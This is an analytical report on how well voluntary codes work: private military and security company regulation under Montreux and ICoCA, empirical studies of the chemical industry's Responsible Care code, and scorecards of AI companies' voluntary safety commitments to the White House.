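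A company may be registered in one country, recruit in three others and work in a fifth for the government of a sixth. Unless the home state's law applies abroad, a victim may have no court that is both willing and able to hear the case. Geneva Academy's *Weapons, Private Military and Security Companies, and International Law* (2026) finds that companies also exploit gaps in the treaties on arms transfers, and describes contractors in Libya who delivered military equipment under the guise of security assistance.

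### Did the Document displace a treaty?

Critics of soft law in this field argue that the Document and the Code replaced the UN working group's draft convention, which would have required states to regulate the companies and provide remedies for victims. Governments that disliked the draft could say they were already addressing the problem through Montreux. In its 2017 report, the group welcomed the voluntary texts but insisted that only "clear legal norms backed by State enforcement" could guarantee accountability, and wanted those norms in a treaty.

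Buzatu and Siebens reply that a new convention would probably lack the support of the states most important to implementing it, and might weaken existing obligations. As a warning, they cite the UN convention against mercenaries, which the General Assembly adopted in 1989. It did not enter into force until 2001, has only 37 ratifications, and is hardly ever enforced. The United States, Britain, Russia and China are not parties.

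The reply is convincing about what was achievable, but it rests on the assumption that powerful states would have opposed binding rules anyway. Having the Montreux Document as a respectable alternative may have made it easier for the United States and Britain to refuse the draft convention, but there is little sign that they would have accepted it otherwise. The American government had resisted binding rules on mercenaries long before 2008.

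The Document did not end the UN talks either. A first round of negotiations between governments ran until 2017 and produced a discussion paper on what a framework might contain. The Human Rights Council then set up a new group, whose mandate it renewed in 2020 and 2023. ICoCA (2025) reported that the group met in April 2025 to discuss a revised fourth draft. Privacy International's *PI's recommendations to amend draft instrument on private military and security companies* reports that the group has since held a seventh session on a revised fifth draft, and asks for stronger rules on surveillance by the companies.

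Governments still have not committed to a treaty. When the Council renewed the mandate in 2020, it asked for an international framework "without prejudging the nature thereof" (UN Human Rights Council, 2022), so the talks could end in another non-binding text.

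## Audits and complaints: what private security companies did

Private security companies agreed to let outsiders check on them while governments were still discussing a treaty. Under the International Code of Conduct, commercial auditors inspect a company's procedures, an association monitors the company and hears complaints, and some large customers want proof that the company takes part. There is good evidence that companies joined this system and obtained certificates, but it is much harder to establish whether their guards treated people better as a result.

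### How the Code reaches a company

Suppose a company that guards oil facilities in Iraq wants to become a certified member of the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA). ICoCA's *Certification* outlines the process, and MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt (2019), in *Certifying Private Security Companies*, explain how it works in practice:

1. The company joins the association. It can enter as a transitional member, which since April 2018 has meant earning certification within two years, or as an affiliate, which commits to the Code without certification.
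2. It hires a commercial auditor, known as a certification body, to check it against a management standard. On land this is either PSC.1, an American standard from 2012, or ISO 18788, an international one from 2015. Companies that guard ships use a third standard, ISO 28007.
3. The auditor examines the company's documents, visits some of its operations and, if satisfied, issues a certificate.
4. The company sends ICoCA the certificate, the audit results, any plan for correcting faults, and its assessment of how its work could harm people's human rights. ICoCA checks the points on which the Code asks for more than the standard does.
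5. Once certified, the company reports on itself every year. ICoCA also follows it through remote tracking, site visits and a network of civil society groups.
6. Anyone whom the company has harmed can complain to ICoCA, and so can anyone with reason to believe that it has broken the Code or is about to. ICoCA's board may suspend a company that violates the Code and then fails to correct the problem or to cooperate in good faith.

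PSC.1 and ISO 18788 are standards for how a company manages itself. They require, for example, a human rights policy and a complaints procedure for local people. An auditor can certify a company that has these in place, but certification is not a finding that its guards have used force lawfully. The US Department of Defense funded the drafting of both standards, and security companies, their customers and consultants dominated the drafting committees.

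ICoCA's reliance on the auditors is the weakest point in the process. The company chooses and pays its auditor, and their contract keeps the results confidential. During almost two years of negotiations over certification, companies and governments insisted that ICoCA should not "duplicate" the audits. ICoCA therefore accepts certificates largely without checking them, and it sees the audit results but not the methods.

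A certificate may also cover only some of a company's operations or some of the countries where it works. Auditors once had to keep a public directory of what each certificate covered, but since their rules were revised in 2015 they need only give this information on request. A villager with a complaint against a certified company may have no easy way to learn whether the certificate applies to the guards outside her village.

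### Which customers require it

| Customer | Requirement | Since |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense | Compliance with PSC.1 or, from 2016, ISO 18788, for guards in combat zones and similar areas abroad | May 2012 |
| US State Department | ICoCA membership for companies that bid to protect diplomats | Announced in 2013 |
| United Nations | Weapons procedures that "should" be consistent with the Code | 2012 |
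| British government | ICoCA membership or certification, as a required or preferred criterion | Date not stated |

The Defense Department requires contractors to comply with ISO 18788 but doesn't require them to have an auditor confirm that they do. When the department added the standard to its rules, someone suggested requiring a certificate from an accredited auditor. The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2016) explains that Congress had allowed the department to consider certificates when comparing bids, but not to demand them.

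The department has other ways to enforce contractors' obligations. Under the current contract clause, *Defense Contractors Performing Private Security Functions Outside the United States* (2023), a company must report every incident in which a guard fires a weapon or its staff's conduct leads to death, injury or property damage. Officials can require the company to replace guards who break the rules. They can also reduce some of the company's fees and count the failure against it in later bids.

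The State Department made its announcement conditional on the Code attracting enough companies. According to a case study that a graduate student wrote for ICoCA, the department's 2020 tender required each bidder to provide a letter from ICoCA confirming that it was a member in good standing, and subcontractors providing security had to be members too. The companies had a lot to gain, since the State Department's *Worldwide Protective Services III* puts the contract's expected ceiling at $15 billion over up to ten years.

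The United Nations' *Armed Private Security Companies* (2012, revised 2023) mentions the Code only in connection with weapons and leaves the mandatory requirements for bidders to separate guidelines. ICoCA's *Certification* includes the British government in a list of clients, along with Switzerland and companies such as Philip Morris International and the bank ABN Amro. Swiss law also requires ICoCA membership for some services.

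These requirements also matter for governments' own legal duties. MacLeod (2015), in *Private Security Companies and Shared Responsibility*, noted that the United States and Britain regarded their participation in the Code and its association as meeting their general duty to ensure that security companies respect human rights. She warned that governments could use the scheme to shift responsibility onto the companies. If so, the Code would give governments an excuse for inaction, unless the audits adequately did what governments would otherwise have to do themselves.

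### What certified companies published

MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt, who had both helped draft the Code and the two land standards, tested the audits by looking at what certified companies had to show the public. Of ICoCA's 92 members, 16 held its certification for work on land, and the study covered all of them. Eight had qualified through PSC.1 and eight through ISO 18788. The auditing firms were MSS Global, which had certified 11 of the companies, and Intertek, which had certified the other five.

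Between February and September 2018, the companies' websites were checked repeatedly for basic human rights documents: the audit certificate and its scope, a public statement committing the company to the standard, evidence that the company assessed human rights risks, and a procedure for complaints from outsiders.

Of the 16 companies, none met every indicator and one did not meet any. Two had no complaints procedure that outsiders could find and use. Seven others had a procedure but did not explain how it worked, such as who would hear a complaint or how long that would take. Five procedures were mainly for employees reporting wrongdoing, although the standards also require a procedure for local communities. Some companies accepted complaints only in English, or only in writing to a head office in another country.

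Some companies certified before 2016 had become worse. Human rights policies and statements of commitment had disappeared from their websites, and one link to a complaints procedure was broken for at least eight months. MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt took this as evidence against the theory that companies gradually absorb a norm until following it becomes routine. They also asked why anyone should trust the confidential parts of an audit if the auditors had missed, or tolerated, faults visible on the companies' public websites.

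They concluded that audits as then practised could not ensure that companies respect human rights, although companies had made some progress in understanding what this involves. They did not reject certification in principle, but they wanted auditors to be trained in human rights, the national bodies that accredit auditors to supervise them more closely, and ICoCA to be allowed to re-examine matters an auditor had already approved. They also saw a commercial reason for auditors to be lenient. Few security companies want certificates, so an auditor that refuses to certify one may lose a customer it can't easily replace.

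The study is strong evidence about the quality of the audits but weak evidence about how guards behave. A company with a broken link on its website may still have a liaison officer who visits villages and settles complaints, and one with an excellent website may employ violent guards. The indicators were also slightly stricter than the two standards, neither of which requires a company to publish its certificate with the exact scope. That could explain why a company missed one indicator, but not why two companies had no usable complaints procedure.

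A later study of a larger group found similar faults. MacLeod and van Amstel (2022), in *Private Military and Security Companies and Gendered Human Rights Challenges*, reviewed the public documents of the 34 companies that ICoCA had certified by January 2021. They had planned to study how companies dealt with harm to women, but found too little material on human rights of any kind. Eight companies had published no human rights documents, and seven had no complaints procedure. Only 13 mentioned sexual exploitation or gender-based violence, which the Code specifically prohibits.

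The problems seemed most common among the most recently certified companies. This pattern suggests that the auditors had not become stricter after the first study. It also means the later results don't show that the original 16 companies got worse, because many of the 34 were new.

### Complaints and expulsions

Complaints could reveal misconduct that an audit misses, but ICoCA receives few. The table combines figures from ICoCA's *Member Monitoring 2022 Summary* (2023), its published figures for the following two years, and its *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025).

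| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints received in the year | 5 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Complaints since ICoCA began work | 43 | 45 | 48 | 57 |
| Companies whose membership or affiliation ended by termination | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The totals don't quite add up, since five complaints in 2024 should have brought the total to 50, but ICoCA gives 48. The numbers are small either way. According to ICoCA, 19 of the 57 complaints alleged a violation of the Code and 23 concerned member companies. Many complainants had apparently turned to an association with no power over the company they were complaining about.

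ICoCA may receive few complaints because companies behave well, or because victims don't know about it or can't reach it. ICoCA's *Registering a Complaint* offers help in English, French, Spanish, Italian and German, and says that civil society members may assist with other languages. More member companies work in Iraq than in any other country, so a typical victim may well speak Arabic or Kurdish. The recent rise in complaints could likewise reflect worse conduct, more members or a better-known procedure.

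By early 2019 ICoCA had not suspended any company for failing to comply with the Code. One of the five terminations in 2022 was for a lack of cooperation in good faith. ICoCA did not give reasons for the other four, but none was for failing to submit the annual self-assessment. Its website has since listed one more termination. The threat of expulsion may still lead some companies to comply, particularly those that would lose a government contract, but ICoCA has rarely carried it out.

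ICoCA has investigated one serious case in some depth. In April 2024, UN human rights experts sent a letter alleging violations at the North Mara mine in Tanzania, which the mining company Barrick runs. The letter mentioned a certified company that guards the mine. ICoCA went there in December for what it called its first field-based review, and its staff spoke to guards, managers, police, civil society groups and community representatives.

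ICoCA found no credible evidence implicating the certified company in abuses. However, the review did not investigate the public security forces at the mine, so it could not settle whether people living nearby had suffered the alleged violations. ICoCA gave its detailed report to Barrick and the security company but published only a summary, so outsiders cannot check most of the evidence for its conclusion. The review, which took place eleven years after the association opened, was still a much better test of conduct than a website.

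### Guards' working conditions

ICoCA, the University of Denver and UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions, have also studied why guards mistreat people. In 2022 they interviewed about 40 experts and surveyed almost 400 security workers on several continents. ICoCA added surveys of nearly 3,000 guards in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda in March 2023.

ICoCA's *When the Abused Becomes the Abuser* (2023) reports that more than half of the workers in the global survey worked shifts of at least 12 hours. In Kenya, 96% of guards said they worked 12-hour days, half worked seven days a week, and only 22% could take a break while on duty. In Uganda, 74% said they faced health and safety risks at work, and 64% of those said the risks affected their performance.

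The researchers concluded that there is a "direct link" between poor conditions and guards' respect for the law. An exhausted guard with little training is plausibly more likely to overreact, but the survey can't show how often that happens because it relied on guards' own reports of their conditions and performance rather than matching their working hours with records of abuse.

The more important finding for the Code is that customers often choose a security company mainly on price. A company can meet a certification requirement by writing the necessary policies, then win the contract by paying its guards less and giving them longer shifts. If bad conditions do lead to abuse, a customer who requires a certificate and then picks the cheapest certified bidder may defeat much of the certificate's purpose.

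### Do certified companies commit fewer abuses?

None of this research shows whether certified companies treat people who live near their guards better than uncertified companies do. The two website studies examined only certified companies and counted documents. The closest thing to a comparison comes from questionnaires that MacLeod collected in 2014 and 2015 from 35 companies, four of which had PSC.1 certificates. When asked whom their work affected outside the company, the certified companies often mentioned local communities, while half of the uncertified ones did not. This is mildly encouraging, but four companies are a very small sample, and the answers don't show how the companies treated those communities.

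A comparison would need a reliable count of incidents for each company, adjusted for the number of guards and the danger of the places where they work. Companies and auditors keep much of this information confidential, and victims seldom complain to ICoCA. A company with a working complaints procedure may also record more abuses than one without, because it hears about more of them.

Even good data could make certification look more effective than it is, because companies choose whether to seek it and better-run companies may find it easier to pass. Suppose certified companies have two unlawful shootings a year for every 1,000 guards, and other companies have five. If the certified companies also had two before their first audit, certification did not lower their rate.

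Customers' own supervision also makes it hard to tell whether PSC.1 changed companies' conduct. After Nisour Square, the State Department assigned its own agents to supervise contractors and required 164 hours of approved training before anyone deployed. If its contractors now behave better, the agents and the training may be the reason.

The Defense Department may be in the best position to find out whether outside audits change companies' conduct. All its contractors in designated areas must report shootings in the same way and comply with the standard, whether or not they hold a certificate. The department could compare how reported shootings changed after companies' first outside audit with how they changed over the same period at companies that worked in the same areas but were never audited. This would not account for every difference between the companies, but it would be far more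 informative than counting documents.

### The text or the contracts?

Companies may have acted because they found the Code persuasive or because their customers required them to. Comparing how many companies took part at each stage helps distinguish these explanations.

| Date | Companies taking part | Certified by ICoCA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2010 | 58 signatories | None |
| September 2013 | 708 signatories | None |
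| October 2018 | 92 members | 16 |
| November 2025 | 177 members and affiliates | 85 |

The early signatures are the best evidence that the Code's text itself influenced companies, because no customer could yet have required membership of the association. But signing required little of companies, and some probably expected governments to ask for it soon. Once joining meant audits and monitoring, the association had only about 13% as many members as the Code had signatories. Mergers and bankruptcies explain some of the fall, since the industry had shrunk after the boom in Iraq and Afghanistan, but most of the signatures did not lead to a lasting commitment.

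Contract requirements seem to better explain what companies did next. In 2018 an industry group counted 40 companies with PSC.1 certificates, but only eight had used them to obtain ICoCA certification. The Defense Department required the PSC.1 standard but not ICoCA's additional checks. Most companies seem to have stopped at what their largest customer required, although ICoCA's certification was newer and some may have been waiting to apply.

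The State Department's influence is also visible in which companies were certified. Seven companies won places on its protective services contract in February 2016 (Hoffman, 2016, *State Dept Chooses 7 for New Worldwide Protective Services Contract*). In 2018, half of the 16 certified companies belonged to the same corporate groups as those winners.

The department does not seem to have enforced its requirement strictly. According to the case study for ICoCA, two of the seven, Sallyport and Acuity, were not members when they won their places and became certified members only in 2022. The author infers that they joined to meet their contractual obligations. This is likely, but it also means companies could win the work first and join years later. The case study also suggests that some earlier contractors lost their places because they had not joined. This is less convincing, since they may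 have lost on price or quality.

Recent growth is harder to attribute to the US government. In the year to October 2025, 34 companies joined ICoCA from 20 countries, including Colombia, Egypt, Mozambique and Uganda. ICoCA credits demand from multinational companies, which increasingly make its certification part of their purchasing. ICoCA has an interest in advertising that demand, but the explanation is reasonable for companies with no prospect of guarding a US embassy. Twelve of the 34 joined as affiliates, which suggests that some companies want to be associated with ICoCA without paying for an audit, or that they are preparing for one.

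The contracts also explain the disappearing documents better than the Code's text does. A company that mainly wanted the certificate might neglect its human rights policy once nobody was checking, while one that had come to believe in the Code would have little reason to remove the policy after passing an audit.

The Code's text still mattered because it gave customers something to require. Congress had told the Defense Department to regulate its contractors, so the department would probably have written a standard without the Code, but that standard might have contained less about the rights of local people. Contracts then gave companies a reason to join the association or obtain a certificate, and companies supplied these because customers checked for them. To change how guards behave, customers would also have to check the guards' conduct, for example by visiting sites and reading incident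 reports, and respond to abuse, for example by withholding payment.

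## Statistics and experiments from other industries

The evidence on cyber operations and private security lacks comparison groups. Every government could read the Tallinn Manuals, and the research on private security does not compare how often certified and uncertified companies commit abuses. The American chemical industry allows such a comparison because some companies joined a voluntary code, others did not, and federal law requires both groups to report their pollution. Researchers can also run experiments to test whether voluntary action weakens support for a law, by telling only some participants about the action. Both kinds of research concern codes that companies adopted for themselves, so they apply only indirectly to manuals by outside experts.

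### The chemical industry's code

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most Americans did not distinguish one company from another. The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted a code named Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

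The code contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. It required "ongoing reduction" of waste and releases without specifying how much, so a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

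*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether a code without penalties had reduced pollution. King and Lenox used the toxic emissions reports that individual plants have had to send to the Environmental Protection Agency since 1987. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

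Companies whose plants were dirtier than expected were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members between 1990 and 1996. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the ten years of data, so a member could truthfully have advertised a large reduction since joining. Only the comparison with non-members shows that the code probably didn't cause the reduction.

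### Self-selection

Companies chose whether to join, so members and non-members may have differed before the code had any effect. This self-selection can bias a comparison in either direction. If companies that find it hard to cut pollution join to get help or improve their image, the code will look less effective than it is. If companies that already plan to build cleaner plants join to get credit for them, it will look more effective than it is.

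King and Lenox tried to deal with this by comparing each company with itself over time, and the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But this method can measure the code's effect only in companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the code had made members worse, and more confident that it had not made them better.

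*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) uses instruments instead. An instrument is something that makes a company more likely to join but does not otherwise affect pollution at the plant under study. Suppose Dow Chemical faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining the code now takes less extra effort, because Dow has to make some of the improvements anyway. If it joins, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member's plant, although nothing in Louisiana has changed. A difference in pollution between that plant and similar plants owned by non-members is then more likely to be due to the code. The second instrument is membership of the trade association before 1989, since those companies must have joined for other reasons, such as lobbying.

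On average, members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals nearly four years of that decline.

This method could make the code look harmful even if it had no effect, for example if Dow moved its dirtiest production from New Jersey to Louisiana. The result was also different in an earlier version of the paper, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee. In that version, members' plants were about 20% worse before correcting for self-selection but only 3% to 5% worse afterward, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the original gap therefore seems to have come from which companies joined. The plausible effects of the code ranged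 from a 2% reduction in pollution to a 12% increase. The evidence that members did no better is therefore stronger than the evidence that they did worse.

### How a code could make its members worse

A code can protect a company from criticism, because after an accident or a complaint the company can point to the code as evidence that it follows accepted practice. King and Lenox compare this to a smoke screen. Without a common code, each company would respond to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could tell from the differences which companies were serious. When all the companies carry the same label, campaigners and regulators find it harder to identify the worst polluters, who can then make less effort than they would have without the code.

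This problem is known as moral hazard. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists it along with free riding and adverse selection, in which poor performers are especially keen to join. All three get worse when outsiders can't see what a company does and the association doesn't punish anyone.

The code may also have led non-members to improve. After 1990 they reduced their emissions faster than before, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn attention to the companies that had not joined. If so, comparing members with non-members understates the code's benefits, because the code also reduced non-members' emissions.

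### Accidents

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, who found more pollution at members' plants, also found fewer accidents there. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) again used instrumental variables, and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead compared members' plants with similar non-members' plants, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the effect is therefore quite uncertain, but both methods suggest that membership reduced accidents.

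A likely reason for the difference is that accidents cost companies a lot of money. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a presentation of this research, puts the American industry's annual losses at $3 billion to $5 billion. A company that learns a safer procedure from a competitor has good reason to use it even if nobody checks, whereas much of the benefit from lower emissions goes to the people who live nearby. This fits the theory that a non-binding text works best where following it is in a company's own interest.

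### What outside certification added

Andrew King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report found his research with Lenox had a direct role in improving Responsible Care. In 2002 the association announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. Certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete it.

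Third-party certification had no detectable effect on pollution from the plants of companies in a voluntary abatement program. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared how emissions changed after 2005 at members' plants and at other chemical plants. This comparison removes any constant difference between the groups, and the study also used instrumental variables to address self-selection.

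*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, a 2013 draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, found that members' emissions fell no faster in percentage terms than non-members'. Members' emissions did fall by 58,000 pounds more per plant, but that comparison is misleading because members started from a much higher level. If one plant goes from 200 tonnes to 160 and another from 100 to 80, the first has cut 20 tonnes more, although both have cut 20%. The draft did find signs of a benefit in 2009 and 2010, but a recession was also disrupting chemical production at the time.

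*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found that accidents did not fall detectably either. This is compatible with the earlier result on accidents, because the study measured what certification added, not what the code had already achieved.

| Study | Plants and years | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 plants, 1987–1996 | Membership and toxic emissions | Slower improvement; no significant difference when comparing companies with themselves |
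| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | Membership and toxic pollution | 15.9% more pollution |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | Membership and accidents | 69.3% fewer accidents; a much smaller reduction with matching |
| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | Certification and emissions | No detectable effect |
| Li and colleagues | 1,136 plants, 1996–2010 | Certification and accidents | No detectable effect |

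The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, not how much it polluted. Certificates for private security companies have the same limitation. But this kind of audit does not always fail. The chemical industry modelled its certification on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. According to the draft by Vidovic and colleagues, the two most systematic studies of ISO 14001 found that certified plants cut pollution more than other plants did.

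Who pays the auditor also matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. These auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and checked their work. The auditors then reported more honestly, and the plants reduced their pollution. But those plants faced legal limits, so an honest report could get them into trouble with a regulator, while a company that breaks a voluntary code has less to fear from an honest report.

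### Does voluntary action weaken support for a law?

One critic of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, used the trade association's confidential documents to argue that it was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. That may have been the motive, but it doesn't show that the effort worked.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) examines this question through experiments on three groups that can press for environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. The researchers reached the activists with help from the conservation group Audubon. They presented participants with companies' voluntary environmental programmes and measured their responses. According to *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, the research covered support for regulation on six environmental issues, including an outright ban.

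Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. The results for activists and officials are particularly important because activists decide which laws to campaign for and officials decide which to draft. If they lose interest in a proposal, voters may never hear of it.

The experiments are good evidence that voluntary action can forestall a law, but the participants were not necessarily fooled. Someone may reasonably prefer a modest improvement now to a harsh law that might never pass, and society may gain from that choice, as in the model by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett. But members of Responsible Care seem to have done less about pollution than they appeared to. Together, these findings suggest that a voluntary programme could weaken support for a law while achieving less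 than it appears to, although the experiments did not measure whether Responsible Care itself had this effect on support. Outside the experiments, people would also hear from campaigners who dispute the companies' claims.

According to *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, researchers had mostly ignored how companies' voluntary efforts affect voters' preferences, and the work of Malhotra and colleagues was a notable exception.

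*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports the closest recent experiment on AI, which gave 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic and lowered their support for regulation. Those messages did not describe promises by AI companies, so the experiment shows only that reassuring information can reduce demand for rules on AI too.

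A larger experiment measured what kind of AI regulation people want. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented proposals. The proposals varied in whether they favoured safety or innovation, whether governments or technology companies would be in charge, and whether regulation would be national or international. Each feature varied separately to show how much it affected people's choices.

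People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. Their preference for government over company control was only about a quarter as large. That preference was clear in China, Germany, Britain and the United States, but absent in India and South Africa, and Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation. People had no clear preference between government and company control of AI in the workplace. Many people seem to care more about what regulation aims for than about who runs it, so companies might win support for a voluntary code if they could present it as strict on safety.

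However, people who trusted technology companies did not support regulation significantly less than others. Reassurance may depend more on what people think of the technology. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that trust in AI itself may reduce support for government intervention, but a survey cannot show which attitude came first.

Demand for binding rules is high in the United States. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* found that likely voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered. The institute advocates regulation, but the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania also found that majorities across the political spectrum thought the government had done too little about AI. Neither poll measured how many respondents would change their minds if all the leading companies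 signed a respected code.

### Voluntary codes as preparation for law

Supporters of voluntary standards reply that such standards can make it easier to legislate later. Officials can see which rules are practical, and companies that already follow them have less reason to oppose making them law. The European Union, for instance, published voluntary ethics guidelines for AI five years before it adopted its AI Act.

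Responsible Care provides some of the best evidence for this view. According to figures that Vidovic and colleagues quote in their draft, government rules covered 13% of the activities in the original code in 1988 and 75% by 2002. The association revised the code partly because the law had come to cover so much of it. The code did not stop governments from regulating most of what it dealt with, but it is less clear that it helped them do so. Bhopal gave legislators a reason to act anyway, and the companies may have written down practices they expected the law to require soon.

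Some laws turn good practice into a duty more directly. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency sets standards for hazardous air pollutants that require chemical plants to install technology that the best plants of their kind already use. Voluntary improvements by the leading companies can raise the legal minimum for everyone. But the leaders need not belong to a voluntary programme, and members of Responsible Care tended to pollute more than other companies.

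The American nuclear power industry has a voluntary body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which evaluates its members' plants. It has twice passed an assessment to the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who considered the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents and called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The industry also had few companies and little competition. In a later article for the Tuck School of Business, King likewise lists outside pressure, from campaigners or the threat of regulation, as a feature of effective programmes, along with impartial checks and a way to revise the rules. The nuclear case shows that a voluntary standard can make an existing regulator more effective, but not that it will lead to the creation of one.

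These cases are compatible with the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues. A voluntary code may reduce support for a law for several years without preventing it, and may even supply some of the law's wording.

### What applies to a text by outside experts

Researchers studying an expert manual would face the same self-selection problem, since companies would choose whether to endorse it. The researchers would also need data that companies can't withhold. The research on Responsible Care was possible only because both members and non-members had to report their emissions, and King and Lenox warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries.

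The trade association needed its members' agreement, and it produced a code with rules about procedures but no required results. Independent experts could avoid this fault, one of the code's main ones, by stating how large a reduction they expect or which test a product must pass. Companies may then refuse to endorse the text, but outsiders can learn more about a company from its refusal than from its signature on a vague code that everyone signs.

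The apparent success with accidents may be harder to reproduce with a manual. The association held thousands of meetings and other forums a year, where companies could learn from each other and put pressure on those that lagged behind. It also offered lobbying and other services that members would lose if it expelled them, though it never used that threat. Experts who write a manual have no members to bring together or expel. Jennifer Nash, who has studied industry codes, also observed that trade associations impose them only where citizens and governments distrust an industry or consider it inherently unsafe. Experts can publish a manual without such pressure, but companies may then have little reason to follow it.

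The political experiments transfer least directly, because they tested voluntary action by companies. A manual that no company has endorsed commits no company to anything, and it might increase support for a law by showing how far companies fall short. It could become an excuse for inaction once companies endorse it, particularly if they all do. In a new experiment, researchers could tell one group of voters and officials only that experts had published a manual, a second group that every leading company had also endorsed it, and a third that independent auditors had confirmed that the companies followed it. If support for a law fell as much in the second group as in the third, companies could get the manual's political benefit by endorsing it without following it.

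## Scorecards: how AI developers have kept voluntary commitments

The largest AI developers made non-binding safety commitments to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, so there is direct evidence of how they treat such texts. Neither set of commitments is an expert manual, because governments and companies settled the wording. Researchers have since compared the commitments with what the companies publish and scored the results.

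### The White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight commitments. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to:

- have people attack new models in search of dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming")
- share information about risks
- protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run a copy
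- reward outsiders who report flaws
- label AI-made images and audio
- report publicly on what their models can do
- do research on risks to society
- help to address society's greatest challenges

The companies meant to follow the commitments until regulation covered the same issues, but the White House did not assign anyone to check whether they did. The commitments did not stop the Biden administration from going further. Three months after they were announced, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that included some binding rules. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the commitments remained.

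*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the original wording of the commitments. The evidence came only from documents that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, so leaks, news reports and outside analyses did not count.

Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Companies passed about half the indicators, so random guesses would have matched about half the time. The scorers did clearly better, but the wording still left a lot of room for interpretation.

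Wang and colleagues found an average score of about 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. OpenAI scored only one indicator higher than Anthropic, so the order at the top means little.

### From a promise to a score

One of the indicators shows how the scoring works. As part of the commitment on model weights, companies promised to set up "a robust insider threat detection program", which would catch employees who try to steal a model. The appendix to an earlier version of the paper gives the evidence that Wang and colleagues found for each company. These are the first three in alphabetical order:

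| Company | Public evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe | None | 0 |
| Amazon | None that concerned Nova, its leading family of models | 0 |
| Anthropic | Its safety policy indicates that it has an insider risk programme | 1 |

Anthropic was the only one of the 16 companies to pass. The other two indicators for the commitment on weights are keeping the weights in a secure environment and limiting access to staff who need it. Anthropic passed the first but failed the second, because its policy discusses tools for managing access but doesn't specify that they restrict access to the weights. It therefore scored two out of three, or 67%. OpenAI and Microsoft also scored 67%, Amazon and Google scored 33%, and the other eleven companies scored 0%. The average was 17%, the lowest for any of the eight commitments.

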